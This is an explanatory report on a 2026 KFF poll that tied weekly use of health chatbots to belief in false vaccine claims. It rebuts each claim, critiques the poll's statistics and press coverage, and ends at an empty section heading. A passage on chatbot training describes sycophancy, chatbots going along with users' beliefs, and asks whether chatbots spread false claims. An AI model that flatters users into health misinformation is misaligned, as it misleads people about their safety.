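# The 2026 KFF poll on health chatbot use and belief in false vaccine claims

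## Background: KFF, the four false vaccine claims and how chatbots answer health questions

In May 2026 KFF, a US health research organisation, asked 2,480 adults whether they thought four false claims about vaccines were true. Adults who asked AI chatbots for health advice at least once a week were more likely to believe some of the claims than adults who never did. (An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language.) This could be because chatbots pass false claims on to their users, or because people who already distrust vaccines also distrust doctors and so ask a chatbot instead. A third factor, such as being young, could also make people more likely both to use chatbots for health advice and to believe the claims.

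### KFF and its poll

KFF is an independent non-profit that does health policy research, opinion polling and journalism. It was formerly called the Kaiser Family Foundation, but has no connection with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. The poll is part of KFF's Health Information and Trust programme. KFF says the programme's job is to track health misinformation in the United States, analyse its effects on people and get news organisations to deal with it. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health charity, supports the programme, and KFF says it keeps full editorial control. In its report on the poll, KFF (2026) says it designed and paid for the survey questions itself, except for the demographic ones, whose cost it shared with the broadcaster CNN.

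KFF's programme exists to counter misinformation, and its report openly takes a position on vaccines by calling the four claims "myths". This position matters less than it otherwise would because the evidence against the claims comes from outside KFF, and the poll measures who believes them.

For its Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust, KFF periodically asks new samples of adults many of the same questions to track changes over time. The poll's figures on the vaccine claims go back to June 2023. KFF's *Health Information and Trust* page links to a dashboard of results on the sources people trust, their attitudes to vaccines, and their use of news, social media and AI for health information. Interviewing for this round ran from 7 to 31 May 2026, and KFF published the findings on 30 June. Many people date the poll to July because most press coverage came then; HealthDay (2026), a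 health news service, ran its story on 13 July.

### The claim that MMR vaccines cause autism

The first false claim in KFF's poll is that science has proven that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, causes autism in children. The idea comes from a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, who described 12 children with bowel complaints and developmental disorders. The parents of eight of them linked the start of the symptoms to the vaccine. The paper had no comparison group, so it could not have established a cause, and many of its details were also wrong. A lawyer with a case against vaccine makers had paid Wakefield, according to *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know* (2026), an article from the US consumer group CSPI. The journal retracted the paper in full in 2010, and Wakefield lost his medical licence.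 IFLScience describes the work as both flawed and fraudulent.

The claim outlived the paper partly because of timing. Children get their first MMR dose at 12 to 15 months, around the age when parents begin to notice signs of autism. The Child Mind Institute, a US charity for children's mental health, quotes a doctor and parent who says it is a normal instinct to look for a link between two things that happen close together. Even if the vaccine played no part, thousands of parents would see the signs appear in the weeks after the injection.

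Comparing children who had the vaccine with children who did not can settle the matter. An early attempt, by Taylor and colleagues in 1999, covered 498 autistic children in the UK. Their age at diagnosis was the same whether they had received MMR before 18 months, after 18 months or never, according to an older text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reprinted by ASAT, an American autism charity. Loss of skills did not cluster after vaccination either.

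Far larger studies followed in Denmark, where national registers record every child's vaccinations and diagnoses. Madsen and colleagues (2002) followed 537,303 children and found autism no more common among the vaccinated. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 children, 6,517 of whom were diagnosed with autism. Vaccinated children were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The data fit anything from a 15% lower rate to a 2% higher one, so any harmful effect would probably be very small. The study also found no increase among children with autistic siblings or other risk factors, whom it examined separately in case the vaccine harmed only vulnerable children. In the United States, Jain and colleagues (2015) found no increase among about 95,000 children with older siblings, including those whose older sibling was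 autistic.

### The claim that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles

This claim draws on an old belief that measles is a mild illness every child gets over, rather than on any single paper. Vaccination has helped this belief persist, because few American parents under 60 have seen a child go through measles. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time critic of vaccines who became US health secretary in 2025, gave the claim prominent support in March of that year, when he said on television that the measles vaccine causes deaths every year and all the illnesses that measles causes.

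The usual US estimates are that about one in five unvaccinated people who catch measles is hospitalized. Around one infected child in 20 develops pneumonia, one in 1,000 develops swelling of the brain, and between one and three in 1,000 die. After MMR vaccination, fever causes a seizure in an estimated one child per 3,000 to 4,000 doses, almost always without lasting harm. A temporary fall in blood platelets follows about one dose in 30,000 to 40,000, and a severe allergic reaction about one in a million. The few deaths that doctors have traced to the vaccine virus occurred in people with badly weakened immune systems, who should not receive live vaccines.

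Recent American figures are consistent with these numbers, though the death counts are small. In 2025 the CDC recorded 2,289 measles cases, 243 hospitalisations and three deaths, or about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 cases. For 2026, Respiratory Therapy (2026), a trade publication, reported 6,039 cases by late November and 14 deaths according to state health agencies, or 2.3 per 1,000. In early September, the publication reported that the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) disputed the measles deaths recorded by then.

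The claim in KFF's poll compares the measles vaccine with measles infection, and the infection is worse by a factor of hundreds or more. A more careful version of the claim would be about the risk of skipping the vaccine. When measles is rare, an unvaccinated child will probably never be exposed to it, so the child's own risk may be small, but only because other children have been vaccinated. Before the vaccine arrived in 1963, nearly every American child caught measles, and 400 to 500 people died of it in a typical year.

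### The claim that mRNA vaccines change DNA

The COVID-19 vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells constantly make their own mRNA by copying stretches of DNA in the nucleus and sending the copies to the rest of the cell. Vaccine mRNA enters the cell in tiny droplets of fat. The cell uses it to make the coronavirus's spike protein, which trains the immune system. Enzymes then break the mRNA down, mostly within days.

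For the vaccines' RNA to alter a person's genes, something would have to copy it back into DNA, the reverse of the usual process. That DNA would then have to enter the nucleus, where an enzyme would have to splice it into a chromosome. The vaccines supply none of the enzymes for this. The claim that they rewrite DNA spread on social media in 2020, before anyone outside a trial had received a dose, and probably owed much to the word "genetic" in descriptions of the technology.

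The claim that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA gained some apparent support in 2022, when a Swedish team, Aldén and colleagues, reported that cells from a human liver cancer line had copied some of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine's RNA into DNA in a dish. Human cells contain a little of the machinery needed to do this, and cancer lines can have unusually large amounts. The team did not show that any of the DNA had entered a chromosome, or that the same copying happens in vaccinated people. People around the world have received more than six billion doses of mRNA vaccine since 2020, KFF notes, and there is no evidence that the technology alters human DNA.

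The claim still circulates. When an advisory panel to the Food and Drug Administration recommended the first mRNA flu vaccine, for adults 50 and over, KFF found social media posts that revived the DNA claim. One doctor with more than 600,000 followers wrongly suggested that all flu vaccines would use mRNA starting the next season.

### The claim that COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus

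American death certificates list COVID-19 for about 1.2 million people. Health authorities have confirmed very few deaths caused by a COVID-19 vaccine. The CDC attributed nine to a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which is no longer used in the United States. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the Food and Drug Administration's head of vaccines, told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children, but the memo did not include the case details others would need to check the claim.

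The much larger numbers that believers cite generally come from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a federal database to which anyone can report a health problem that follows a vaccination. Health workers were required to report every death they knew of that followed a COVID-19 vaccination, whatever the cause. By the spring of 2023, VAERS held about 19,000 US reports of death after some 670 million doses. With so many doses given, and most of the early ones going to the old and the sick, many people were bound to die soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. VAERS is used to spot possible problems that need a proper study, and its reports can't establish how many deaths the vaccines caused. Even if the vaccines had caused all 19,000 deaths, the virus would still have killed about sixty times as many people.

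Doubters also argue that hospitals wrote COVID-19 on the death certificates of people who died of something else. Researchers can avoid relying on death certificates by counting how many more people died than in a normal year. The World Health Organization used this method to estimate 14.9 million extra deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, well above the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported. Another argument is that vaccine deaths are hidden among the COVID-19 deaths, but about 350,000 of the American deaths occurred in 2020, and the vaccination campaign began on 14 December of that year.

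### Measles outbreaks and the altered CDC page

Respondents answered KFF's questions during the largest measles epidemic in the United States for decades. The country had declared measles eliminated in 2000, meaning that no chain of infection had lasted 12 months or more. An epidemic that began in Texas in early 2025 spread to 45 states. CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026) reports 2,288 confirmed cases for 2025 and 1,814 for the first months of 2026. When interviewing ended, it was still unclear whether the infections formed one unbroken chain, as ABC News (2026) reported on 5 June. In November, the Pan American Health Organization ruled that the United States had lost its elimination status, according to an update to Michaud's *Measles Elimination Status* (2025).

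MMR coverage among children starting kindergarten fell from about 95% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25. Measles spreads so easily that a community needs around 95% coverage to stop it. About 93% of the people who caught measles in 2026 were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, according to the July figures in Contemporary Pediatrics' *US measles cases surpass 2025 total, hit highest level since 1991* (2026).

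Official advice had also changed. For years the CDC had told parents that vaccines do not cause autism, and CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) stated that research had found no link between autism and any vaccine ingredient. The agency rewrote the page on 19 November 2025 (the date given in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*). The new version stated that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines contribute to the condition. Koda reported for CNN that Kennedy directed the change.

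The new text relies on a real gap in the research. Expert reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But a lack of studies on one vaccine is not evidence that it does harm, and researchers have studied MMR. Even the rewritten page includes the reviews' finding, with a high strength of evidence, of no association between MMR and autism. It then lists three objections: the research is observational, much of it comes from countries with other vaccination schedules, and it does not account for vulnerable subgroups. Researchers have to rely on observational studies because a trial that withheld MMR from children at random would be unethical. The sibling analyses from Denmark and the United States at least largely address the other two objections.

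The National Academies, whose reports the CDC had cited, replied within days. Their *Statement on CDC's Changes to Guidance on Vaccines and Autism* (2025) supports the position that vaccines do not cause autism and objects that the agency left out the wider body of research on vaccine safety.

The page has changed slightly since. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" had stayed above the new text, with an asterisk. In April 2026 the footnote to CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* attributed this to an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a doctor who had voted to confirm Kennedy after receiving promises about vaccines. In July Cassidy announced his support for the administration's nominee to lead the CDC after changes to the page (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*). By September the footnote no longer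 mentioned the agreement and instead stated that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. The page still stated that the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based.

In May 2026, the CDC's webpage on autism and vaccines cast doubt on the scientific consensus. It did not say that the MMR vaccine has been *proven* to cause autism, which is the claim KFF asked about, but it could easily have moved a reader from "definitely false" to "probably false", or a step further. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026), from KFF's own newsroom, covers President Trump's order on childhood vaccines, which dates from August and so cannot have affected the answers.

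### How a chatbot produces a health answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text and adjusting the numbers to make the right continuation more likely. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its answer about MMR and autism therefore depends on patterns in what people have written on the subject, including the false claim, many rebuttals and medical papers, rather than on a store of checked facts. The wording of the question also matters, because a question phrased the way vaccine sceptics write resembles passages in the training text that lead to sceptical answers.

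Further training then shapes how the model responds. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these judgements to build a second model that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them, then adjust the chatbot towards higher scores. This makes answers clearer and more cautious, and it lets developers discourage dangerous medical advice. But people tend to like answers that agree with them, so the training can also reward sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. Companies also train chatbots on written rules or on problems with checkable solutions, partly to counteract this.

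Many chatbots can also search the web. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns some pages, and the system adds text from those pages to the model's input. The model then summarises that text and usually adds links. The answer can be more up to date than the training data, but it also depends on which pages the search returns. If a query about autism returns the CDC page, the November 2025 text can appear in an answer without the model being retrained.

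Search engines now do much the same for people who never open a chatbot. In May 2024, Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above ordinary results for US users. Someone who searches for "measles vaccine side effects" may read one without choosing to consult an AI, and may well not think of it when a pollster asks about using AI for health advice.

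## What the poll asked and what it found

### The sample

KFF reports that it found 1,977 of its 2,480 respondents through a random sample of home addresses, and interviewed 1,819 of them online and 158 by phone. It found the other 503 by randomly dialling prepaid mobile numbers. Of that group, 223 answered by phone and 280 answered online after receiving a text invitation. Prepaid phones are more common among people on low incomes, who can be hard to reach by post. Each respondent received $15. Seventy-three people answered in Spanish and the rest in English.

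Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, so KFF gave some respondents' answers more weight than others' to make the sample resemble the adult population. It relied mainly on Census Bureau figures for age, gender, education, race and region, and also adjusted for how people voted in 2024 and how often they use the internet. The internet adjustment matters because about 85% of respondents answered online, and a sample with too many heavy internet users would probably overstate how many people use AI.

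KFF sampled more heavily where it expected to reach Black and Hispanic adults, and got 435 Black and 420 Hispanic respondents. It then weighted the results to match these groups' shares of the population. KFF removed 39 people who rushed, skipped many questions, failed attention checks or lived in a different state from the sampled address. The margin of sampling error is plus or minus 3 percentage points for the full sample and larger for subgroups.

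### The questions and their order

After CNN's questions, KFF asked about the safety of vaccines for children. It found that 81% of adults were very or somewhat confident that the MMR vaccine is safe, and 48% were confident about the COVID-19 vaccines. KFF then presented the false claims in random order, asking whether the person had heard or read each one and, immediately afterwards, whether they thought it was definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false. Some people got the answers in reverse order, so that a habit of picking the first option would not bias the totals. KFF did not offer a "don't know" option. People could still say it on the phone or skip the question online, but only 1% to 3% did so for any claim.

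KFF then asked how often, if at all, people used "artificial intelligence (AI) tools or chatbots" to find health information and advice, and gave ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Claude as examples. Seven per cent said every day, 13% at least once a week, 9% at least once a month, 31% occasionally and 41% never. This report calls the daily and weekly groups, 20% of adults in total, weekly AI health users, and the 41% who answered "never" non-users. "Occasionally" is vague and could include someone who had asked a chatbot a single health question months earlier.

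KFF asked about vaccine beliefs before it asked about AI, so the AI questions cannot have influenced what people said about vaccines. But KFF did not ask what people use chatbots to find out, so someone who plans meals for diabetes with ChatGPT every morning and has never asked it about a vaccine counts as a weekly AI health user. KFF also did not ask which chatbot people used, as the web portal GMX notes in its news story *Chatbot users are more likely to believe vaccine myths*.

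Fifty-six per cent of adults were confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI, compared with 61% for social media, 77% for family and friends and 80% for a doctor or other provider. Among people who use social media for health information, 67% follow up with a health professional on what they find there at least some of the time. KFF did not ask chatbot users the same question, so the poll cannot show whether the people who rely on AI most check it least. KFF published the results on social media and AI use separately, on 17 June.

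Near the end of the poll, among demographic questions such as age and income group, KFF asked whether people had a doctor or other medical provider they trust to answer questions about their own health. Eighty-four per cent said yes.

### How many adults believe the claims

The table shows how the whole sample answered, in percentages of all adults.

| Claim | Had heard it | Definitely true | Probably true | Probably false | Definitely false |
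|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccines are proven to cause autism | 66 | 4 | 22 | 39 | 33 |
| Measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 29 | 3 | 14 | 38 | 44 |
| mRNA vaccines can change DNA | 36 | 4 | 20 | 43 | 31 |
| COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus | 46 | 8 | 19 | 34 | 39 |

KFF usually combines the two "true" answers, and this report uses "endorse" to mean giving either one. By that measure, 27% of adults endorse the claim about COVID-19 deaths, 26% the MMR claim, 24% the mRNA claim and 17% the claim about the measles vaccine.

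Most people who endorsed a claim said it was probably true rather than definitely true. For the MMR claim, "probably" answers outnumbered "definitely" answers by more than five to one. The COVID-19 claim had the most "definitely" answers, but they came from fewer than a third of the people who endorsed it.

KFF calls adults who say a claim is "probably true" or "probably false" the "malleable middle". This group makes up 61% of adults on MMR and autism, 52% on the measles vaccine, 63% on mRNA and 53% on COVID-19 deaths. The poll did not test whether these people are open to persuasion, though the name implies it. The group includes both people who lean towards the truth and people who lean away from it, and more of them lean towards it on every claim.

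The lack of a "don't know" option probably inflated the share of people who answered "probably true" or "probably false." People were asked to judge each claim whether or not they had heard it, and 64% had not heard the claim that mRNA vaccines can change DNA before the poll. Those with no view had to lean one way or the other unless they skipped the question. The mRNA claim drew the most "probably" answers of the four, which is consistent with many people guessing.

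### AI use and belief

Thirty-five per cent of people who use AI weekly for health information endorse the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of non-users. In its news release, *Poll* (2026), KFF describes the figures for weekly users of AI and of social media together as about twice those for people who never use them, though the ratio for AI alone is 1.75.

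People who use AI for health monthly or occasionally fall in between, at 29%, according to Atta (2026), in *Provider Trust, Social Media Use Can Shape Vaccine Myth Belief*, an article for the *American Journal of Managed Care*. Belief rises with use, but it rises more between people who never use AI for health and occasional users (nine points) than between occasional and weekly users (six points). If chatbots' answers were convincing people of the claim, one might expect a bigger difference between occasional and weekly users. The pattern also fits a simpler account, in which people who never use AI for health differ from everyone else in ways unrelated to chatbots' answers.

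Weekly AI health users make up a fifth of adults and about a quarter of the adults who endorse the MMR claim. Non-users are less likely to endorse it but make up a larger share of those who do, about three in ten, because there are twice as many non-users as weekly users. Around two-thirds of weekly users do not endorse the claim.

The differences are smaller on two of the other claims. GMX reports that 29% of weekly AI health users endorse the mRNA claim, compared with 20% of non-users, and that 22% think the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles, compared with 15% of non-users. KFF says the relationship between AI use and belief remains after controlling for age, race and ethnicity, education and party.

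KFF reports no link between AI use and belief in the fourth claim, that COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus. This is a little surprising, because that claim has the most firm believers and is popular with people who distrust the medical establishment. If weekly AI health users were simply people who had given up on doctors and health agencies, they should stand out most on this claim. If chatbots were generally pushing people towards false beliefs about vaccines, it is hard to see why this one would be an exception. The two groups may still have given different answers, even though KFF did not count AI use as tied to this claim.

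Not knowing what people asked chatbots also limits the case against them. Suppose a third of weekly AI health users had ever asked a chatbot about vaccines. To account for the whole 15-point gap on MMR and autism, chatbot answers would need to have raised belief among that third by about 45 points, an enormous effect for any source of information. If nearly all weekly users had asked about vaccines, a much more ordinary effect of about 15 points would be enough.

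### Social media and trusted providers

KFF reported the AI result alongside results for people who use social media for health information at least weekly (26% of adults) and people without a provider they trust (16%). The table shows the share of each group that endorses each claim. EMARKETER's *Consumers with trusted providers are less likely to believe vaccine myths*, a briefing from a market research company, gives the provider figures and the social media figure on COVID-19 deaths.

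| Claim | AI for health: weekly v. never | Social media for health: weekly v. never | Trusted provider: without v. with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccines are proven to cause autism | 35% v. 20% | 37% v. 16% | 39% v. 24% |
| Measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 22% v. 15% | gap of at least 10 points | 27% v. 16% |
| mRNA vaccines can change DNA | 29% v. 20% | gap of at least 10 points | 36% v. 21% |
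| COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus | no link reported | 36% v. 21% | 46% v. 24% |

Of the three factors, AI use has the weakest overall association with belief in the false claims. KFF found that social media use is associated with belief in all four, and its gap on MMR and autism is wider than the one for AI use. Lacking a trusted provider is also associated with belief in all four, most strongly for the claim about COVID-19 deaths, where the gap is 22 points.

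On the claim linking MMR vaccines to autism, the gaps for AI use and for lacking a trusted provider are both 15 points, but they are measured differently. The provider gap compares adults who lack a trusted provider with all other adults, while the AI gap leaves out the 40% of adults between the two groups it compares. Measuring weekly users against all other adults makes the AI and social media gaps easier to compare with the provider gap. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 24% of adults who are not weekly AI health users endorse the MMR claim, which makes the AI gap 11 points. The same calculation gives about 14 points for social media, and the provider gap stays at 15.

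One person can belong to all three groups. A young man with no insurance and no regular doctor may well look up his symptoms on TikTok and then ask ChatGPT about them, and he would add to each of these gaps. KFF found that 36% of adults without a trusted provider are uninsured, compared with 7% of those who have one. It also warns that a person may lack a trusted provider because they distrust doctors in general, rather than because they cannot get to one. In that case, distrust might lead to both the vaccine beliefs and the search for other sources of advice.

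KFF found some direct evidence that access to care affects where people look for health information. Among those who use social media for health information at least occasionally, 42% said one reason was that they had no regular provider or could not afford a visit, though only 17% called this a major reason. More said they wanted quick answers (73%) or to learn from people with the same condition (76%).

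KFF (2026) reports on its polling dashboard that Republicans are consistently more likely than Democrats to believe or lean towards the vaccine claims, as are adults without a college degree compared with graduates. Adults aged 30 to 49 endorse the claims more often than older adults do, and Black adults more often than white adults. Hispanic adults are more likely than white adults to endorse the two claims about measles vaccines.

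### The five belief groups

The malleable middle describes answers to one claim at a time, so the same person can be in it for MMR and outside it for mRNA. In this poll KFF also sorted people by their answers to all four claims together. KFF defines five groups:

- Consistent myth believers (1% of adults) say all four claims are true, at least three of them definitely.
- Leaned myth believers (6%) also say all four are true, but at least two only probably.
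- The mixed middle (31%) give both true and false answers, and at least two of their four answers are "probably".
- Leaned myth deniers (26%) say all four are false, at least two of them only probably.
- Consistent myth deniers (29%) say all four are false, at least three of them definitely.

Another 3% fit none of the groups because they gave a mixture of true and false answers but were sure of at least three. A further 3% did not answer. KFF reports the combined share of the two believer groups as 8%, not 7%, because of rounding.

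Someone can be right about three of the four claims and still fall in the mixed middle, for example by calling two definitely false, a third probably false and the MMR claim probably true. Someone who answers "probably false" to all four is less certain overall but counts as a leaned denier. The mixed middle is mostly people who have not taken a side on vaccines as a whole and who judge each claim separately.

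Among weekly social media users, 41% are in the mixed middle, compared with 21% of people who never use social media for health. People who use AI for health at least occasionally are also somewhat more likely than non-users to be in this group, but KFF says the difference is smaller than for social media. Writing about the same poll on 9 July, KFF said weekly users of AI for health are also more likely than non-users to be in the group.

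The AI result therefore at least partly reflects uncertainty, which makes it harder to guess whether chatbot use leads to uncertainty or the reverse. A chatbot's wavering answer about vaccines could leave people unsure, but people who are already unsure also have more reason to ask a chatbot than people who have made up their minds.

The share of people in the mixed middle varies more by political affiliation than by use of either technology. It is 44% among Republicans, 31% among independents and 18% among Democrats. It is 40% among Hispanic adults, 35% among Black adults and 28% among white adults, and 36% among people without a college degree compared with 23% among graduates. Adults under 30 are also above average, at 36%, according to Atta.

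### Parents

The sample included 682 parents of children under 18, of whom 22% said they had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine other than flu or COVID-19. These parents were far more likely to endorse every claim than parents who had kept their children up to date: 57% versus 30% for MMR and autism, 55% versus 29% for COVID-19 deaths, 52% versus 23% for mRNA, and 43% versus 18% for the measles vaccine. These gaps are wider than any published for AI users.

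Even so, 45% of the parents who had skipped or delayed a vaccine were in the mixed middle. Being unsure may be enough to make a parent put off an appointment. Some parents may also have missed a vaccination for practical reasons and become more receptive to the claims afterwards. KFF compared parents by what they had done about vaccines, not by how they used chatbots, so these results do not link chatbot use to missed vaccinations.

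### How KFF and the press presented the results

The headline of KFF's news release says that people without a trusted provider are more likely to endorse vaccine myths, then adds people who often use social media or AI as a second group. The text of the release keeps that order. HealthDay's story follows the release almost word for word, and EMARKETER also led with providers. Atta's headline mentions provider trust and social media but not AI.

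Other outlets reversed this. The news agency dpa-AFX's 1 July story, *KFF Poll Finds AI Health Chatbot Users More Likely To Believe Vaccine Myths* (2026), mentions chatbots in its headline and first sentence. GMX did the same, mentioned social media further down and left out trusted providers. It correctly called the result a correlation, but said that the findings add to concern about AI's role in spreading medical misinformation. A reader would easily conclude that the poll had found chatbots spreading it.

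Editors probably chose that angle because hundreds of millions of people have only recently begun asking chatbots about their health, while few readers would be surprised that people without a doctor they trust are more suspicious of vaccines. The figures in these stories are accurate, but the stories overemphasize the weakest of KFF's three links by making it the main news. Someone who read only the headline would not know about the other two.

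The summary at the top of Healthcare Purchasing News' *Uncertainty Around Vaccine Myths Among U.S. Adults Suggests Opportunities to Counter Misinformation* misreports two of the poll's findings. It states that nearly half of adults believe COVID vaccines cause more deaths than the virus and that 36% think mRNA vaccines can change DNA, but those are the shares who had heard the claims. 27% endorse the first claim and 24% endorse the second. The summary also treats a correlation as a cause when it states that trust in providers "significantly reduces" belief in vaccine myths.

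CIDRAP News, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, covered the poll on the day KFF released it. Its article, *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026), focuses instead on how many people are unsure and mentions AI only briefly, together with social media. Alex Montero, a KFF analyst and the report's lead author, told CIDRAP News that more people are on the side of the truth but at least half express uncertainty. Montero also saw a possible opening because parents who skip or delay vaccines are more often unsure than firmly convinced.

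Drew Altman, KFF's founding president and chief executive, made a similar argument a week later in *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think* (Altman, 2026). He stresses how few people hold these beliefs firmly. Depending on the claim, 3% to 8% of adults call it definitely true, and only 1.3% say so of all four. For the claim about COVID-19 deaths, almost five times as many people say it is definitely false as say it is definitely true, and the ratio is higher for the other claims. Altman thinks that a surge of social media posts about a vaccine myth is usually a small group of existing believers talking to one another. He also thinks the influencers, politicians and journalists who amplify myths probably do more harm by further confusing the "muddled middle" than by winning converts. The column does not mention chatbots.

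The poll's numbers support Altman, though 8% of American adults is around 20 million people. The poll provides less evidence about who is behind the posts, because KFF did not ask people what they share online. The small number of firm believers is also less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the parents who had skipped or delayed a vaccine were unsure about the claims rather than convinced by them.

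## How much the poll's numbers can bear

KFF interviewed 2,480 people to describe more than 260 million adults, and another random sample would have given somewhat different percentages. Chance could therefore have made the 15-point gap between weekly AI health users and non-users on MMR and autism too large or too small. KFF publishes margins of error for groups such as Republicans and parents but not for these two groups, so readers have to calculate the gap's margin of error themselves.

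### Sampling error

Weekly AI health users are 20% of the sample, or about 500 people, and non-users are 41%, or about 1,000. These group sizes are assumptions based on weighted percentages, because KFF does not say how many people it interviewed in each group.

The standard error of a percentage is the typical distance between the sample's figure and the true one. If a fraction p of n randomly chosen people give an answer, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The calculation for the gap then goes as follows:

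- For weekly AI health users, √(0.35 × 0.65 / 500) gives 2.1 percentage points.
- For non-users, √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) gives 1.3 points.
- For the difference between the two groups, √(2.1² + 1.3²) gives about 2.5 points.
- About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the margin on the gap is 1.96 × 2.5, or about 4.9 points.

That answer assumes a simple random sample. KFF weighted the answers, which makes a sample less precise than its size suggests. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which weighting multiplies the square of the standard error. KFF does not state the design effect, but its published margins allow a rough estimate. A simple random sample of 2,480 would have a margin of about 2 points, and KFF gives 3, which implies a design effect of about 2.3. The same calculation for the subgroups gives values from 1.3 to 2.3,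 all of them rough because KFF rounds its margins. With a design effect of 2, the margin on the gap grows by a factor of √2, from 4.9 to about 7 points.

The gap is therefore about 15 points, with a range of 8 to 22. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the MMR result. The assumptions would have to be badly wrong for the range to include zero, with a design effect above 9.

The other claims are less secure. The table applies the same method to them.

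| Claim | Weekly AI health users v. non-users | Gap in points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccines are proven to cause autism | 35% v. 20% | 15 | 8 to 22 |
| mRNA vaccines can change DNA | 29% v. 20% | 9 | 2 to 16 |
| Measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 22% v. 15% | 7 | 1 to 13 |
| COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus | not published | not published | not published |

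The range for the gap on the measles vaccine nearly reaches zero. For the claim about COVID-19 deaths, the margin of error on a gap would be about 7 points, so a gap of 5 or 6 points would probably have failed the usual significance test, and KFF would have had no link to report. The difference between the three claims with a link and the one without may therefore be much smaller than it sounds, and the true gaps on the measles vaccine and on COVID-19 deaths could easily be the same.

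Sampling error also makes two comparisons uncertain. Belief in the MMR claim is 6 points higher among weekly AI health users than among monthly and occasional users, but the margin on that difference is about 7 points, so the poll cannot show that belief keeps rising with heavier use. The gap for social media on the same claim is 21 points, with a margin of about 6. Its range overlaps with the range for AI, and the poll does not firmly establish whether social media or AI has the stronger link with belief in the claim.

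### What controlling for age, race, education and party does

A margin of error covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for other differences between weekly AI health users and non-users that could explain a gap in their answers, so KFF also controlled for some of their characteristics.

Party is a good example. In April 2025 KFF found that 35% of Republicans endorsed the MMR claim, compared with 10% of Democrats, according to Axios' *Measles misinformation taking hold amid outbreak* (2025). If chatbots had no effect on anyone, but weekly AI health users were 60% Republican and 40% Democratic, and non-users the reverse, then 25% of weekly users would endorse the claim (0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 10) and 20% of non-users would. This 5-point gap would come entirely from party, and it would disappear if we compared users with non-users within each party.

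A regression model makes this kind of comparison for several characteristics at once. It estimates how much belief differs between users and non-users of the same age, ethnicity, education and party. This difference is the adjusted association.

A characteristic can create a gap only if it is associated with both chatbot use and belief. Age is associated with both. KFF found that adults aged 30 to 49 are among the most likely to use AI for health, and that they endorse the vaccine claims more than older adults do. More educated people are, if anything, slightly more likely to use AI for health but less likely to endorse the claims, so allowing for education should leave the gap about the same or widen it a little. Ethnicity might explain part of the pattern across claims. Hispanic adults are more likely than white adults to use AI for health and to endorse the two claims about measles vaccines,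 but KFF mentions no such difference for the claim about COVID-19 deaths.

The raw percentages include the effects of all these differences, and KFF has not published the gap that remains without them. It states only that the relationship "continues to be significant" after the controls, meaning that it is too large to put down to chance. With a margin of about 7 points, adjusted gaps of 8 and 14 points would both be significant, though they would be very different findings.

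KFF has not published the model either, so readers cannot tell what kind of regression it was, whether it compared weekly users with non-users or with everyone else, or what the results were for each claim. The list of controls may also be incomplete, since KFF introduces it with "factors like".

KFF's report and news release also differ in how they describe the control for insurance coverage. The report lists it as a control for the link between belief and lacking a trusted provider, but not for the links with AI and social media. The news release, *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026), covers all three links in one sentence and lists insurance status among the controls. KFF may have run the AI model both with and without insurance coverage, or may have merged two lists of controls in the release.

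A bigger omission is that neither document indicates whether KFF controlled for social media use or having a trusted provider in its AI result, though it asked every respondent about both. KFF also asked about support for Make America Healthy Again, the movement around Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Because 41% of adults call themselves supporters and only 26% call themselves Republicans, controlling for party would capture only some of any effect of supporting the movement. Parenthood may also matter, since 36% of parents endorse the MMR claim, compared with 26% of all adults, but KFF does not list it among its controls.

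Adding more controls could make the estimate worse. If asking a chatbot leads some people to stop relying on their doctor, and this makes them more open to false claims, then adjusting for having a trusted provider would remove part of a real effect of chatbots. KFF could address this by publishing the gap with and without that control.

### Explanations that fit the gap

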